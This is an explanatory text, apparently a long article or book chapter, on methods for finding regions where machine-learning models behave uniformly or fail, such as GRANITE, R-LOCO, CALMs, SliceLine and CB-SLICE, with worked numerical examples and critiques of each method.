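Herbinger and colleagues point out that these results describe their own model, not COMPAS. They gave their model the defendants' ethnicity as a feature, so it could rely on ethnicity even if COMPAS does not. Concluding from these results that COMPAS relies on ethnicity would be the kind of error Rudin warned about.

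The number of curves to examine grows quickly with the number of features. For a spam filter with 57 features, two rounds of screening left 12, and GADGET divided the emails into five regions, which reduced the spread by 67 per cent. That leaves 12 plots with five curves each, one for each region, or 60 curves in total.

### Regions where explanations agree

ICE, SHAP and partial dependence agree where features do not interact. *GRANITE* uses this to find regions by searching for splits that make two chosen explanation methods agree as closely as possible. In the same paper, Herbinger and colleagues show that REPID and GADGET are special cases of this approach.

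*GRANITE* also deals with a second cause of disagreement, which is correlation between features. The paper's full example adds two features to the drug model:

$$f = 3x_1x_2 + s + 2l$$

Let $s$ be 1 for smokers and −1 for non-smokers, and let $l$ be a measure of lung damage that averages 1 among smokers and −1 among non-smokers, with a standard deviation of 1 in each group. Half of the patients smoke. For a patient with $l = 1$, a method that treats the features as independent gives lung damage an effect of 2 × 1 = 2. Other methods also use $l$ to predict $s$. The average value of $s$ among patients with $l = 1$ is 0.76, because most of them smoke, so these methods give lung damage an effect of 2 + 0.76 = 2.76.

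The first number describes how the model uses $l$, and the second describes the output that a person who knows only $l$ should expect. Among smokers, knowing $l$ adds no information about $s$, and the two kinds of method agree. Splitting on smoking therefore removes this disagreement, just as splitting on the gene removes the disagreement about the dose.

Herbinger and colleagues measured the effect on the bike data. They found the regions on one part of the data and measured the remaining disagreement on another, with the disagreement before any split set at 100 per cent. For a neural network, the averages over five runs were:

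| Explanations compared | Up to 2 regions | Up to 4 regions | Up to 8 regions |
|---|---|---|---|
| ICE curves and partial dependence | 26% | 10% | 3% |
| Two measures of feature importance, with and without allowance for correlation | 21% | 9% | 2% |
| Two kinds of average curve, with and without allowance for correlation | 37% | 15% | 11% |

The figures show that the regions also work for new cases, although a fall was expected because the program chooses its splits to reduce this quantity. Results for two other kinds of model were similar.

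Comparing explanations takes a lot of computation, because the program combines each patient's value of a feature with every other patient's remaining features and runs the model on each combination. For 1,000 patients and ten features, this takes ten million runs. The memory needed grows with the square of the number of patients, so the researchers used a sample of 1,000.

### Gradual changes

Herbinger and colleagues say that *GRANITE* works best when effects change abruptly, as the effect of the hour does between working days and days off. If an effect changes gradually, the program may need many regions, and each will still contain a mixture of effects.

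Suppose the gene in the drug model were a continuous measurement, spread evenly between −1 and 1. The slope for the dose would then take every value from −3 to 3. Cutting the gene's range into $k$ equal bands leaves $1/k^2$ of the squared disagreement, which is 25 per cent for two bands, 6 per cent for four and 1.6 per cent for eight. With eight bands, the slope still varies by 0.75 within each one.

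These percentages are close to the first row of the table above. A program that keeps halving a smooth effect will produce much the same numbers, so a steep fall in disagreement is not evidence that a model has separate regimes. The depression network has both separate regimes and a smooth change. The effect of smoking is constant up to age 40 and from age 60 on, but grows by 0.1 with each year in between. A border at 50 or 55 makes the description easier to read, but the score does not jump there.

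*GRANITE* offers a partial remedy by letting the user tell the program to remove only interactions that involve three or more features. On the bike data, this led to a single split, by working day. The user then sees the joint effect of hour and temperature as a surface for each type of day. A surface is harder to read than a curve, but it does not cut a gradual change into steps.

### Clustering local explanations

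A program can compute a local explanation for every case and group cases with similar explanations, instead of splitting on features. VINE does this with ICE curves, and CohEx does it with SHAP values. MAME merges the local explanations of similar cases step by step into a tree, and SUBPLEX lets an analyst adjust the clusters on screen.

A cluster is only a list of cases, so it still needs a description. After clustering, VINE fits a small decision tree to find conditions that roughly describe each cluster. Herbinger and colleagues note that clustering often produces regions that people cannot interpret, whereas a tree defines every region by its conditions.

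The regions a program finds also depend on which kind of explanation it clusters. In the drug model, SHAP gives the same values to a carrier with a dose one unit above average and a non-carrier with a dose one unit below. A program that clusters SHAP values will therefore put the two people in the same group, while one that clusters ICE curves will separate them.

Amoukou and Brunel propose clustering a different quantity. Their method, R-LOCO, asks how much worse the prediction becomes if a feature is missing. A program trains one model with all the features and one without each feature $j$, and for every case calculates

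$$\Delta_j = \big(y - f_{-j}(x)\big)^2 - \big(y - f(x)\big)^2$$

where $f_{-j}$ is the model without feature $j$. To explain a black-box model, $y$ is that model's output. The program then groups cases with similar lists of $\Delta$ values and gives each case the average list of its group.

This works well on the predictor for which SHAP went wrong, in which feature 6 selects the formula. For the same input as before, the exact value of $\Delta$ is 0.01 for features 1 and 2, 0.49 for feature 6, and zero for features 3 and 4, which the predictor ignored.

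Amoukou and Brunel tested the method on this predictor and two harder ones, counting how many of the top places went to features that the predictor had really used. The last row shows what random guessing would achieve:

| Method | Sums of features (%) | Curved effects (%) | Products of features (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-LOCO | 97 | 86 | 67 |
| R-LOCO, but grouping cases by their raw features | 89 | 74 | 65 |
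| The same importance measure without groups | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| LIME | 53 | 43 | 44 |
| SHAP | 41 | 30 | 44 |
| Random guessing | 40 | 33 | 50 |

Most of the improvement comes from using groups at all, since even groups based on the raw features do far better than no groups on the first two predictors. Grouping by importance adds between 2 and 12 points. On products of features, R-LOCO is not far above chance, but it would have reached 94 per cent with the correct groups, so its weakness there is the clustering.

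The drug model is also a product, and R-LOCO fails on it. If either the dose or the gene is left out, the best prediction is zero, so both $\Delta$ values equal the square of the output. They are 9 for a carrier one unit above the average dose, and also 9 for a non-carrier with the same dose. Amoukou and Brunel describe this kind of failure and suggest adding the signed difference $f(x) - f_{-j}(x)$ for each feature to the patient's list. This separates the two patients, since the carrier gets 3 and the non-carrier gets −3. But a non-carrier one unit below the average dose has the same list as the carrier, 9, 9, 3 and 3, so the two groups still overlap completely, as they do with SHAP.

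As printed, the rule for placing new cases assigns each one to the group with the smallest total distance, which favours small groups. For example, suppose a patient is at a distance of 5 from each of the 10 cases in one group and a distance of 1 from each of the 100 cases in another. The rule would place the patient in the first group, because its total distance is 50 and the second group's is 100. Using the average distance instead would avoid this.

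Results on real data were mixed. The researchers set the features that each method ranked highest to zero and measured how much the model's error rose. R-LOCO did best on a diabetes dataset. On Californian house prices, it was best at finding the top three features, but FD-Trees, a method related to GADGET, was slightly better further down the ranking. On the diabetes data, clustering SHAP values was no better than using them directly. Unless the researchers had rescaled the data, zero is an unrealistic value for some features, such as the latitude of a Californian house.

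On the housing data, R-LOCO took 33.5 seconds to prepare and then 0.03 seconds to explain the test cases, while SHAP took 20.7 seconds in total and LIME took 34.7. R-LOCO's speed is therefore an advantage only when a hospital explains the same model's predictions for many patients. R-LOCO also used up to 2.7 gigabytes of memory, compared with about 7 megabytes for SHAP. But like MUSE, it needs only a table of cases and outputs, and it never has to run the black-box model on altered inputs.

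### Regions that are sufficient and necessary

A doctor may care less about the effect of each feature than about when the model gives a certain output. An anchor answers only half of this question, because the same output may be just as common where its rule does not hold. Chen, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *Regional Explanations via Causal Sufficiency and Necessity*, look for regions that the output rarely occurs outside. Their method, SNRE, scores an input region $A$ and a set of outputs $B$ by

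$$\text{PNS}(A, B) = P\big(f(X) \in B \mid X \in A\big) \times P\big(f(X) \notin B \mid X \notin A\big)$$

PNS stands for "probability of necessity and sufficiency". The first factor is high if cases inside the region almost always get the output, and the second is high if cases outside it almost never do.

The ten patients from the MUSE example show how the score works. Let $B$ be the label "depression" and $A$ the patients who do not exercise. All five of them get the label, so the first factor is 1. Of the five who exercise, three are labelled healthy, so the second factor is 0.6, and the score is 0.6. For the region "smokers", the factors are ¾ and ⅓, so the score is 0.25. This is the highest possible score for a region unrelated to the output, because if the same share $p$ of cases get the output inside and outside the region, the score is $p(1-p)$, which never exceeds ¼.

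SNRE does not use simple conditions like these. It draws the border of $A$ as a quadratic surface,

$$x^\top W x + v^\top x + b \le 0$$

which can take the form of a tilted ellipse or its equivalent in more dimensions. The program adjusts the surface, the output range and a selection of features together, in small steps that raise the score. To take these steps it needs gradients of the model, so SNRE is unsuitable for a model that a vendor offers only through its outputs.

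On four datasets, SNRE reached higher scores on new cases than 17 other methods:

| Dataset | SNRE | Best other method | Interpretable decision sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mushrooms | 0.988 | 0.966 | 0.255 |
| Loan repayment | 0.982 | 0.881 | 0.559 |
| Phishing websites | 0.950 | 0.893 | 0.328 |
| German credit | 0.750 | 0.720 | 0.464 |

The comparison favours SNRE in two ways. SNRE was built to maximise the score in the table, while the rule methods were built to imitate labels. Chen and colleagues also evaluated SNRE with the output range it had learned, but used a fixed range for the other methods. SNRE's regions seem fairly stable, since they changed little when the researchers added noise to the data SNRE learned them from.

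The larger difficulty is that the result is hard to read. With 20 features, a quadratic surface has 231 coefficients before the program drops any features, and on the phishing data SNRE had 9,452 adjustable numbers in all. Chen and colleagues call such surfaces interpretable because mathematicians can work out their centres and axes. A doctor would find a condition such as "does not exercise" far more useful, even if it scored lower. Box-shaped regions, which simple conditions can describe, did score lower on both datasets where the researchers tried them.

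Training took about 12 minutes on the phishing data. Most of the rule methods needed between 25 seconds and 7 minutes, and the slowest took 55 minutes.

### Models built from regions

All of these methods describe an existing model, and the description never matches the model exactly. A developer can avoid this mismatch by using the regional description itself as the model. *Interpretability-by-Design with Accurate Locally Additive Models and Conditional Feature Effects* (2026) proposes such models, called conditionally additive local models (CALMs).

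The starting point is the generalised additive model, or GAM, which draws one curve for each feature and adds up the values. A GAM is easy to read but cannot represent interactions. A CALM has several curves for a feature and uses conditions on the other features to select one:

$$\text{prediction} = \beta_0 + \sum_{i} f_i^{(r_i)}(x_i)$$

Here $r_i$ is the region that determines which curve applies to feature $i$. For a yes-or-no outcome, another function turns the sum into a probability. The drug model would be a CALM with two lines for the dose, one for carriers and one for everyone else.

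To find the regions, a program first trains an accurate black-box model. It then splits the cases separately for each feature, as REPID does, and keeps only the splits that clearly help reproduce the black box's predictions. Finally, it fits the curves to the real outcomes. The program uses the black box to help locate the borders, but not to make the final predictions.

In a CALM for the bike data, 8 a.m. contributes +246 rentals on a working day and −122 on a day off, and a reader can take both numbers from the plot. A feature's own curve does not show its full effect when the feature also selects which curve another feature uses. Temperature and year each have one curve for the hours up to 6 a.m. and another from 7 a.m., so moving a prediction from 6 to 7 a.m. adds between 36 and 334 rentals that the hour curve does not show. The plot marks such places with a dotted line and an arrow for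 the direction of the jump.

The researchers compared CALMs with other models on 24 datasets, and counted a difference only if it was larger than the variation between repeated tests. CALMs were never worse than a GAM. Against XGBoost, a leading black-box method that combines many small decision trees, the results depended on the task:

| Task | CALM as good or better | XGBoost better |
|---|---|---|
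| Predicting a label (10 datasets) | 6 | 4 |
| Predicting a number (14 datasets) | 3 | 11 |

Where XGBoost beat the GAM, CALMs typically closed about a third of the gap. With three levels of conditions instead of two, they closed 41 per cent of it when predicting labels and 49 per cent when predicting numbers, but there were roughly twice as many interactions to read. A hospital has good reason to try a CALM before it accepts a black box for a task like predicting depression, though it can expect to lose some accuracy if it uses a CALM to predict a quantity.

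A CALM approximated a gradual interaction well in one artificial test, where the effect of one feature changed smoothly with another. A GAM explained 53 per cent of the variation in the outcome, a CALM with four curves for the feature explained 96 per cent, and a model with a surface for each pair of features explained 97 per cent. When the effect depended on the signs of two other features at once, the CALM explained 99 per cent. The model with surfaces explained only 71 per cent, because a surface for two features cannot represent an interaction of three.

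Most CALMs took less than a minute to train on a laptop. Their structure was fairly stable. When the researchers trained them five times on overlapping parts of the data, 71 per cent of the features had exactly the same conditions every time. The conditions for the other features varied, so the conditions a CALM learns are not necessarily facts about the world.

The researchers also asked 25 people how a prediction would change if the hour changed. They answered 54 per cent of the questions correctly with the CALM's curves and 34 per cent with the plots of a model that uses surfaces. People therefore got nearly half of the answers wrong with the CALM's curves, even though those curves are the model itself. Everyone saw the two models in the same order, so practice may have affected the difference between them.

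## How can one find the regions where a model fails?

A model can behave uniformly in a region and still be wrong throughout it. If the doctor has the correct diagnoses, they can look for groups in which the model's labels are often wrong. Researchers call such a group a slice and the search for such groups slice discovery.

Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, state the problem formally. Let $\ell$ be the loss on one case, for example 1 for a wrong label and 0 for a right one. The program looks for a slice $S$ whose average loss exceeds the overall average by more than a set margin $\epsilon$:

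$$\mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y) \mid (X,Y) \in S\big] > \mathbb{E}\big[\ell(f(X), Y)\big] + \epsilon$$

The slice should also be as coherent as possible, meaning that its members share something recognisable. Without this requirement, one could simply choose the set of all the model's mistakes, which has an error rate of 100 per cent, but the doctor could not tell whether her next patient belonged to it. The search must also use cases that the model did not train on, since deep networks often fit their training data almost perfectly and so make few mistakes on it.

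Suppose a clinic has 4,000 patients with confirmed diagnoses, and the depression model misclassifies 200 of them (5 per cent). Among the 200 patients over 70 who exercise, it misclassifies 48 (24 per cent). With a margin of 10 percentage points, this group is a slice.

### Searching a table

When the data is in a table, a program can describe slices using the named features. The difficulty is the number of combinations. If there are ten features with three values each, a slice can fix each feature at one value or leave it open, so there are more than a million possible slices.

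*Automated Data Slicing for Model Validation* (Chung, Kraska and colleagues, 2018) proposed Slice Finder, which starts with slices defined by a single condition and adds conditions one at a time. It compares the average loss in each slice with the average for everyone else, and reports the slice if the difference is statistically significant and large compared with how much the loss varies from person to person. It does not subdivide a slice it has reported, because a narrower slice would cover fewer people and take longer to describe. For a model that predicted whether people earned over $50,000, the largest slice it found was "married", which contained 14,065 of about 30,000 people.

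Stopping early can hide the real source of the errors. Pastor, de Alfaro and Baralis, in *Looking for Trouble*, built a test with ten yes-or-no features and a model that is wrong in half of the cases where the features $a$, $b$ and $c$ are all equal, and right otherwise:

| Slice | Error rate |
|---|---|
| Everyone | 12.5% |
| $a = 1$ | 12.5% |
| $a = 1$ and $b = 1$ | 25% |
| $a = 1$, $b = 1$ and $c = 1$ | 50% |

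With its default settings, Slice Finder reported the six pairs of this kind and stopped before it reached the two triples that contain all the errors. It found the triples when the researchers raised its threshold, but a user would not know in advance which threshold to set. The second row also shows that a program cannot safely skip a slice just because its error rate looks normal.

Pastor and colleagues' own program, DivExplorer, avoids the problem by examining every combination that covers at least a chosen share of the cases. The search stays feasible because, as in the first step of MUSE, the program can discard a rare combination along with all narrower versions of it. With the minimum share set at 1 per cent, DivExplorer took less than 20 seconds on five of six datasets.

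One of these datasets contains the risk scores that COMPAS gave to 6,172 defendants and whether they later re-offended. COMPAS wrongly predicted re-offending for 8.8 per cent of the people who did not re-offend. For African-American men aged 25 to 45 with more than three prior crimes, the figure was 30.8 per cent. COMPAS also failed to predict re-offending for 69.8 per cent of the people who did re-offend, and for 92.9 per cent of Caucasian re-offenders over 45. Pastor and colleagues calculated these figures using only COMPAS's outputs and the true outcomes, so the figures describe COMPAS itself rather than an imitation of it.

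A complete search also returns too many groups to read. On the income data, DivExplorer found 4,534. Removing the groups whose extra conditions changed the error rate by less than 5 percentage points left 40.

### Skipping slices without missing the worst

Sagadeeva and Boehm (2021), in *SliceLine*, rank slices by a score and skip only those that cannot reach the top of the ranking. For a slice $S$ in a table of $n$ cases, the score is

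$$\text{score}(S) = \alpha\left(\frac{\text{error rate in } S}{\text{overall error rate}} - 1\right) - (1-\alpha)\left(\frac{n}{|S|} - 1\right)$$

The first part raises the score of slices with a high error rate, and the second lowers the score of small slices. The weight $\alpha$ was 0.95 in most of the experiments. The slice of patients over 70 who exercise has 4.8 times the overall error rate and contains a twentieth of the patients, so it scores 0.95 × 3.8 − 0.05 × 19 = 2.66.

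Narrowing a slice can raise its error rate but not its number of errors. Suppose the clinic has 160 smokers in their twenties, and the model is wrong about eight of them. Any narrower slice of this group has at most eight errors and at most 160 patients. The highest possible score within these limits is −1.2, and a slice must score above zero to count. The program can therefore skip every slice inside this group without checking the patients in it.

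This made a very large search possible. On a table of advertising data with 192 million rows, splitting every feature into its separate values gave 75.6 million possible conditions, of which only 209 held for at least 1 per cent of the rows. SliceLine searched combinations of up to six conditions in under 45 minutes on a computer cluster. On two smaller tables with strongly correlated features, Sagadeeva and Boehm had to stop at three or four conditions, because even long combinations covered many rows.

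The weight needs care. Sagadeeva and Boehm list 0.5 as the default in their description of the algorithm, and say that this balances error against size. With that weight, however, the formula simplifies to

$$\text{score}(S) = \frac{n}{2|S|}\big(\text{share of all errors that fall in } S - 1\big)$$

which can never be above zero. A user who kept the default would get no slices at all.

### Groups that look bad by luck

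A program that examines thousands of slices will find some with many errors even if the model is equally reliable for everyone. Suppose the chance of an error is 5 per cent for every patient. A slice of 40 patients then has two errors on average, and the probability of six or more is

$$P(\text{errors} \ge 6) = 1 - \sum_{k=0}^{5}\binom{40}{k}\,0.05^k\,0.95^{40-k} \approx 0.014$$

For one slice chosen in advance, six errors would be fairly good evidence of a problem. But a search over 1,000 independent slices of this size would find about 14 such slices by chance. If the slices overlap, the expected number is still about 14, but the false alarms tend to cluster, because the same few patients with wrong predictions make several slices look bad.

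A simple correction is to demand stronger evidence. To keep the chance of any false alarm in 1,000 slices below 5 per cent, the doctor could require a probability below 0.005 per cent for each slice, which means at least ten errors in 40. But the doctor would then miss some real problems. A slice with a true error rate of 20 per cent would reach ten errors only 27 per cent of the time.

Slice Finder uses a more flexible correction called α-investing. The program starts with a budget for false alarms and adds to it whenever it finds a significant slice. It stakes the whole budget on each test instead of saving some for later ones. It tests larger slices first, since they are more likely to be real. The aim is to keep the expected number of false discoveries below a chosen fraction, such as 5 per cent, of the expected number of discoveries. In most of their experiments, though, Chung and colleagues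 assumed that every slice was significant, and one version of the program then reported slices of seven and five people.

Sagadeeva and Boehm argue that SliceLine's minimum slice size, its short list of results and a manual check make false discoveries unlikely. For the clinic, this depends on the weight $\alpha$. The default minimum size for 4,000 patients is 40. With $\alpha$ = 0.95, a slice of 40 needs 13 errors to score above zero, which almost never happens by chance. With $\alpha$ = 0.99, the highest weight they tried, five errors are enough, and about 48 in every 1,000 such slices would have that many by chance.

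The most dependable remedy is to confirm a slice on fresh data. The doctor writes down the description, collects 40 new patients who fit it, and only then compares the model's labels with the diagnoses. If she again requires six errors, each of the 14 lucky slices has a 1.4 per cent chance of passing, so on average about 0.2 of them pass. A slice with a true error rate of 20 per cent passes 84 per cent of the time. The new cases also correct the estimate of the slice's error rate. A lucky slice had an error rate of at least 15 per cent in the search but will average 5 per cent on new patients. Forty cases can be enough to reveal a bad slice, but showing that a region is safe usually takes many more.

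This check works no matter how the doctor arrived at the description. That matters for images and text, where nobody can count how many groups a clustering program has implicitly searched.

### When the data have no named features

Image data consists of pixels, with no column for properties such as whether a photo was taken in snow. People can label these properties by hand, but this is expensive, and they may not think of the property that causes the errors. Most methods therefore use another trained network to convert each image into a list of numbers called an embedding, so that similar images have similar embeddings. They then look for groups of errors among the embeddings.

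Spotlight searches for dense areas with a high average loss. Domino clusters images by embedding, true label and model output together. It uses CLIP, a network that places images and captions in the same space, so it can also describe a cluster using phrases that lie close to it.

Yu and colleagues object that such methods pursue coherence only indirectly. Their own method, MCSD, measures it. The program links each image to its nearest neighbours and defines the compactness of a slice as the average number of these links per image that stay within the slice. It then gives each image a weight $w_i$ between 0 and 1 and chooses the weights that maximise

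$$\sum_i w_i \ell_i + \lambda \sum_{i,j} w_i w_j q_{ij}$$

where $\ell_i$ is the loss on image $i$, and $q_{ij}$ is 1 if $j$ is one of the nearest neighbours of $i$ and 0 otherwise. A limit on the sum of the weights keeps the slice small. The first term favours errors and the second favours images that are neighbours of one another, with $\lambda$ setting the balance.

Yu and colleagues tested this on a benchmark of models with known weak groups. The table shows what percentage of the top ten images in a slice belonged to the known group, according to why the model was weak there:

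| Method | Misleading correlation | Rare group | Wrong labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| MCSD | 47.4 | 61.1 | 60.6 |
| Domino | 36.2 | 52.5 | 51.7 |
| Spotlight | 32.3 | 28.7 | 43.2 |
| PlaneSpot | 26.1 | 18.1 | 29.4 |

Even the best method is wrong about roughly four to five of its ten most typical images. All four methods also depend on the embedding. If a model fails on X-rays from one brand of scanner, and the embedding does not capture the difference between scanners, those X-rays will not lie close together, so the program is unlikely to group them.

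### Slices made of the model's own concepts

A cluster in another network's embedding may have little to do with how the model under study works. *CB-SLICE* (Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2026) avoids this problem by studying concept bottleneck models, which predict in two stages. The first network estimates the probability that each concept in a named list, such as "water in the background", applies to the image. The second computes the label from these probabilities alone. A developer can overwrite a concept's probability and see how the label changes.

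CB-SLICE takes only the images that the model got wrong and works in three steps:

1. **Find the concepts that can change the label.** For each image, the program sets a concept to "absent" and then to "present", and measures how far the model's output moves. It keeps the concepts with the largest average effect for each class.
2. **Group the errors.** The program clusters the images by how confident the model is about each of these concepts. It favours clusters whose members share both their true concepts and the model's estimates of them, so that each cluster contains similar mistakes.
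3. **Name each group.** The program overwrites the concepts again, one at a time. The ones that most affect whether an image belongs to the cluster become its keywords.

The effect in step 1 is

$$T_i = (1 - c_i)\,D(y_{i=0} \,\|\, y) + c_i\,D(y_{i=1} \,\|\, y)$$

where $c_i$ is the estimated probability of concept $i$, and $y$ is the model's output, a probability for each label. $y_{i=0}$ and $y_{i=1}$ are the outputs after the concept has been set to absent or present. $D$ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities that is zero if they are the same.

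Suppose the model gives a small landbird an 80 per cent probability of being a waterbird and a 90 per cent probability of being medium-sized. Setting "medium-sized" to absent lowers the waterbird probability to 20 per cent, a divergence of 0.83. Setting it to present raises the probability to 85 per cent, a divergence of 0.008. The effect is 0.1 × 0.83 + 0.9 × 0.008 ≈ 0.09. If the model gave "medium-sized" a probability of 99 per cent, the effect would be only about 0.02, because the correct setting, absent, would have a weight of 0.01. Step 1 can therefore underrate the model's most confident mistakes.

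Konforti and colleagues compared CB-SLICE with other methods on four sets of images with known weak groups. In each cell, the first number is the percentage of the ten most typical images that belonged to the known group, and the second is the percentage of the whole slice that did:

| Dataset | CB-SLICE | Domino | GEORGE | HiBug2 | Spotlight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Birds on land or water | 78 / 70 | 72 / 17 | 22 / 13 | 20 / 25 | 5 / 4 |
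| Faces | 92 / 66 | 63 / 45 | 49 / 17 | 55 / 51 | 0 / 9 |
| Cats and dogs | 82 / 76 | 70 / 51 | 83 / 69 | 60 / 49 | 20 / 10 |
| Sums of two digits | 95 / 90 | 44 / 20 | 17 / 9 | 50 / 56 | 5 / 1 |

These figures are for concept bottleneck models whose two parts the researchers trained one after the other. CB-SLICE's lead was similar when they trained both parts together.

CB-SLICE had two advantages in this test. Its concepts include the properties that define several of the weak groups, such as the background behind a bird. It also considers only images the model got wrong, which Konforti and colleagues name as a likely reason for its lead. But because a CB-SLICE cluster contains only errors, the cluster alone does not show how often the model succeeds on similar images. For example, the model was right about roughly 80 per cent of landbirds on water, one of the known weak groups. To find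 out whether a cluster meets the formal definition of a slice, a developer has to turn its keywords into a description and measure the error rate among all the images that fit.

The method also needs a suitable model and a good list of concepts. A hospital with an ordinary network could train a concept bottleneck model on the same images, but the new model might fail on different patients than the original network does.

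### Language models

Slice discovery needs a definition of an error, but ordinary text has no obvious one because many different words can continue a sentence. *BEHAVIORBOX* (Tjuatja and Neubig, 2025) instead compares two language models and looks for kinds of text that one predicts better than the other.

The usual summary is perplexity, which is lower when a model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually occur. On about 80 million words of web pages, code, books and articles, Llama 2 and OLMo 2, two families of open models, had almost the same perplexity:

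| Model | Llama 2 | OLMo 2 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 9.86 | 9.80 |
| 13 billion weights | 8.77 | 8.76 |
| 7 billion weights, after further training for conversation | 13.91 | 12.76 |

To find differences that these averages hide, BehaviorBox describes each word by 768 numbers that represent its context and by the two probabilities that the models gave it. It then trains a sparse autoencoder, which researchers also use to break down a network's activations, to express these descriptions through 3,000 features. For each feature, the program collects up to 50 words that activate it most strongly. It keeps the feature if the two models' probabilities for these words typically differ by more than 10 percentage points or by a factor of more than about 2.7. A word with probabilities of 0.3 and 0.15 meets the first condition, and a rare word with 0.003 and 0.001 meets the second. Claude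 3.5 Sonnet then proposes a label for each group of words, and the researchers correct or discard labels that do not fit.

The resulting groups can be very specific, such as "were" in phrases like "if you were", or exclamation marks after emotional statements. The larger models were better at archaic spelling and dialect. The models with conversational training had worse perplexity overall but were better at some kinds of dialogue. BehaviorBox also found differences between models with nearly equal perplexity, such as how well they predicted formatting.

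The probabilities help to form the groups, so a difference between the two models within a group is partly a result of the grouping. A label such as "archaic spelling" is therefore a hypothesis, which one can test by comparing the models on new text with archaic spelling. Predicting the next word well also does not necessarily mean giving correct answers, which is what most users care about.

Success is easier to define for systems that carry out tasks. *CASPER* (Muse, Briand and colleagues, 2026) studies programs that use a language model to repair software faults. A repair succeeds if the corrected code passes its tests. Developers often change the prompt or switch to a newer model, and the new version may do better overall but fail at tasks the old one could do. CASPER divides the test cases into slices in which the old version mostly succeeded or mostly failed. It then runs a few cases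 from each slice on the new version and estimates which slices the new version probably handles worse than the old one did.

CASPER uses the system's logs to group cases into slices by how the system worked on them. One measure is how much the system moves between stages such as exploring the code, editing it and testing the result. A low value suggests that it got stuck in one stage, and a high value that it jumped back and forth. CASPER's slices had more consistent results than those of two clustering methods, and its ranking was faster than a random order, a weak baseline, at finding the slices that had got worse. When a slice is defined by movement between stages, someone still has to read the cases to find out which topics or skills are affected.

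### Do people draw the right conclusion from a slice?

Once a program has grouped some images, a person usually looks at them and decides what they have in common. *Where Does My Model Underperform?* (Johnson, Cabrera and colleagues, 2023) describes an early test of this step. Fifteen computer science students each saw 12 sets of 20 images and wrote one hypothesis per set about where an image model fails. The model had to detect objects such as giraffes, skis and broccoli. The sets came from Domino, from a similar method called PlaneSpot, or from a random selection of the model's errors.

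The researchers then searched for more images that matched each hypothesis. They counted it as correct if the model's accuracy on them was at least 20 percentage points lower than on the object in general. They found enough images to check 136 of the 180 hypotheses:

| Source of the images | Correct hypotheses | Images that fitted the student's description |
|---|---|---|
| Domino | 73% | 12.9 of 20 |
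| PlaneSpot | 49% | 12.8 of 20 |
| Random errors | 35% | 8.8 of 20 |

Domino clearly helped. PlaneSpot's advantage over random errors could be due to chance, and about half of the hypotheses it led to were wrong. The matching images came from the same collection that the programs searched, so this check was less strict than one on new data.

Hypotheses were no more likely to be correct when most of a slice's images fitted the description. When at least 15 of the 20 images fitted, 60 per cent of the hypotheses were correct, compared with 61 per cent for all Domino and PlaneSpot slices. This is probably because these programs tend to select images that the model gets wrong. Suppose a model misses 30 per cent of giraffes, whether or not they are behind trees. Among 200 photographs of giraffes behind trees, it misses 60, and a program could pick 20 of those. Someone who saw only those 20 would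 naturally, but wrongly, blame the trees.

People also disagreed about what the slices showed. Three students described each slice, and all three gave the same description for only a quarter of the Domino and PlaneSpot slices. For 30 per cent of the slices, they gave three different descriptions.

Slices of a table come with a description, which removes this source of disagreement. Pastor and colleagues deliberately biased a model against people over 45 charged with minor offences, and asked 35 students to find the affected group. Of the students who saw DivExplorer's results, 89 per cent named the group or one of its two conditions, compared with 38 per cent of those who saw LIME explanations and 20 per cent of those who saw only examples of the model's outputs. Most students who saw Slice Finder's results named just one of the two conditions, because the program had stopped at single conditions.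 Only about nine students saw each type of information, but the gap between DivExplorer and LIME is large.

Some newer tools have a language model write the description. *VISLIX* (Yan, Xuan and colleagues, 2025) does this for models that detect objects such as cars. For each error, GPT-3.5 generates questions about the image, and a second model that takes the image as input answers them. After up to ten rounds, GPT-3.5 summarises the likely cause. In one example, a detector had mistaken three barrels for a car, and the wider image showed that they were in a motorcycle's sidecar. Users can also describe a slice in words, and the tool finds matching cases and computes the error rates. Several students in the 2023 study had wanted to see more images to check their guesses, which this search allows.

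A fluent description can still be wrong. Konforti and colleagues found that, for a group of misclassified women's faces, one method that uses an outside language model produced the keyword "native", and Domino produced "man".

### From where to why

Even a confirmed slice shows only where a model fails, not why. The income model's high loss for married people could mean that it handles them badly, or that their incomes are harder to predict from the available features. A better model would help in the first case, but in the second no model could do much better without more information. If the recorded outcomes are wrong, as they are for some groups in Yu and colleagues' benchmark, some predictions counted as errors may be correct.

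Concept bottleneck models can narrow down the cause of a failure, because a developer can check which of the two stages went wrong. In the test with sums of digits, one slice contained images in which the first stage had misread a 3 on the right as a 2, so the model gave 5 instead of 6. Training on more varied pictures of the digit 3 should help. In another slice, the model had recognised both digits as 1, but the second stage gave the wrong sum. In training, 90 per cent of the images with two 1s had been red, but the images in this slice were not, so the second stage had seen too few examples like them. Adding more uncoloured pairs of 1s to the training data should help with this.

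The bird images show how a description of where a model fails can suggest the wrong cause. A developer who learned that the model was weak on landbirds photographed on water would probably blame the background, even though the model got about 80 per cent of these images right. In the slice that CB-SLICE found, the model had also misclassified the birds as medium-sized, and about 94 per cent of medium-sized birds in the data were waterbirds, so the mistaken size is a plausible cause. CB-SLICE's keywords do not prove this, because the program chooses them for their effect on membership of the cluster, not on the label. The developer can test it directly by correcting the size, leaving the background unchanged, and checking whether the model now gives the label "landbird".

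## Can an explanation agree with the model and still mislead?

When two features go together in the data, a surrogate can match every label and still give the wrong reason for it.

Suppose a lender's model uses only an applicant's race, rejecting all Black applicants and accepting all white ones. The town is segregated, so all 400 Black applicants in the lender's records have a southern postcode and all 600 white applicants have a northern one. An explanation program that works from these records may return the rule "reject applicants with a southern postcode and accept everyone else". The rule agrees with the model on all 1,000 applicants, a fidelity of 100 per cent, although the model never uses the postcode.

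If a tenth of each group moves to the other side of town, the rule wrongly predicts the model's decision for 100 of the 1,000 people, and its fidelity falls to 90 per cent. The model would still reject a Black applicant who read the rule and moved north to get a loan.

Features rarely coincide this neatly, but a few exceptions do little to show which one the model uses. If 20 of the 1,000 applicants had lived in the other group's part of town from the start, the rule would have had a fidelity of 98 per cent. Those 20 people would be the only evidence in the records that the model uses race, and a reader could easily dismiss them as a small error. Someone who can run the model could settle the question by changing an applicant's postcode but not her race. MUSE cannot do this, because it uses only the table.

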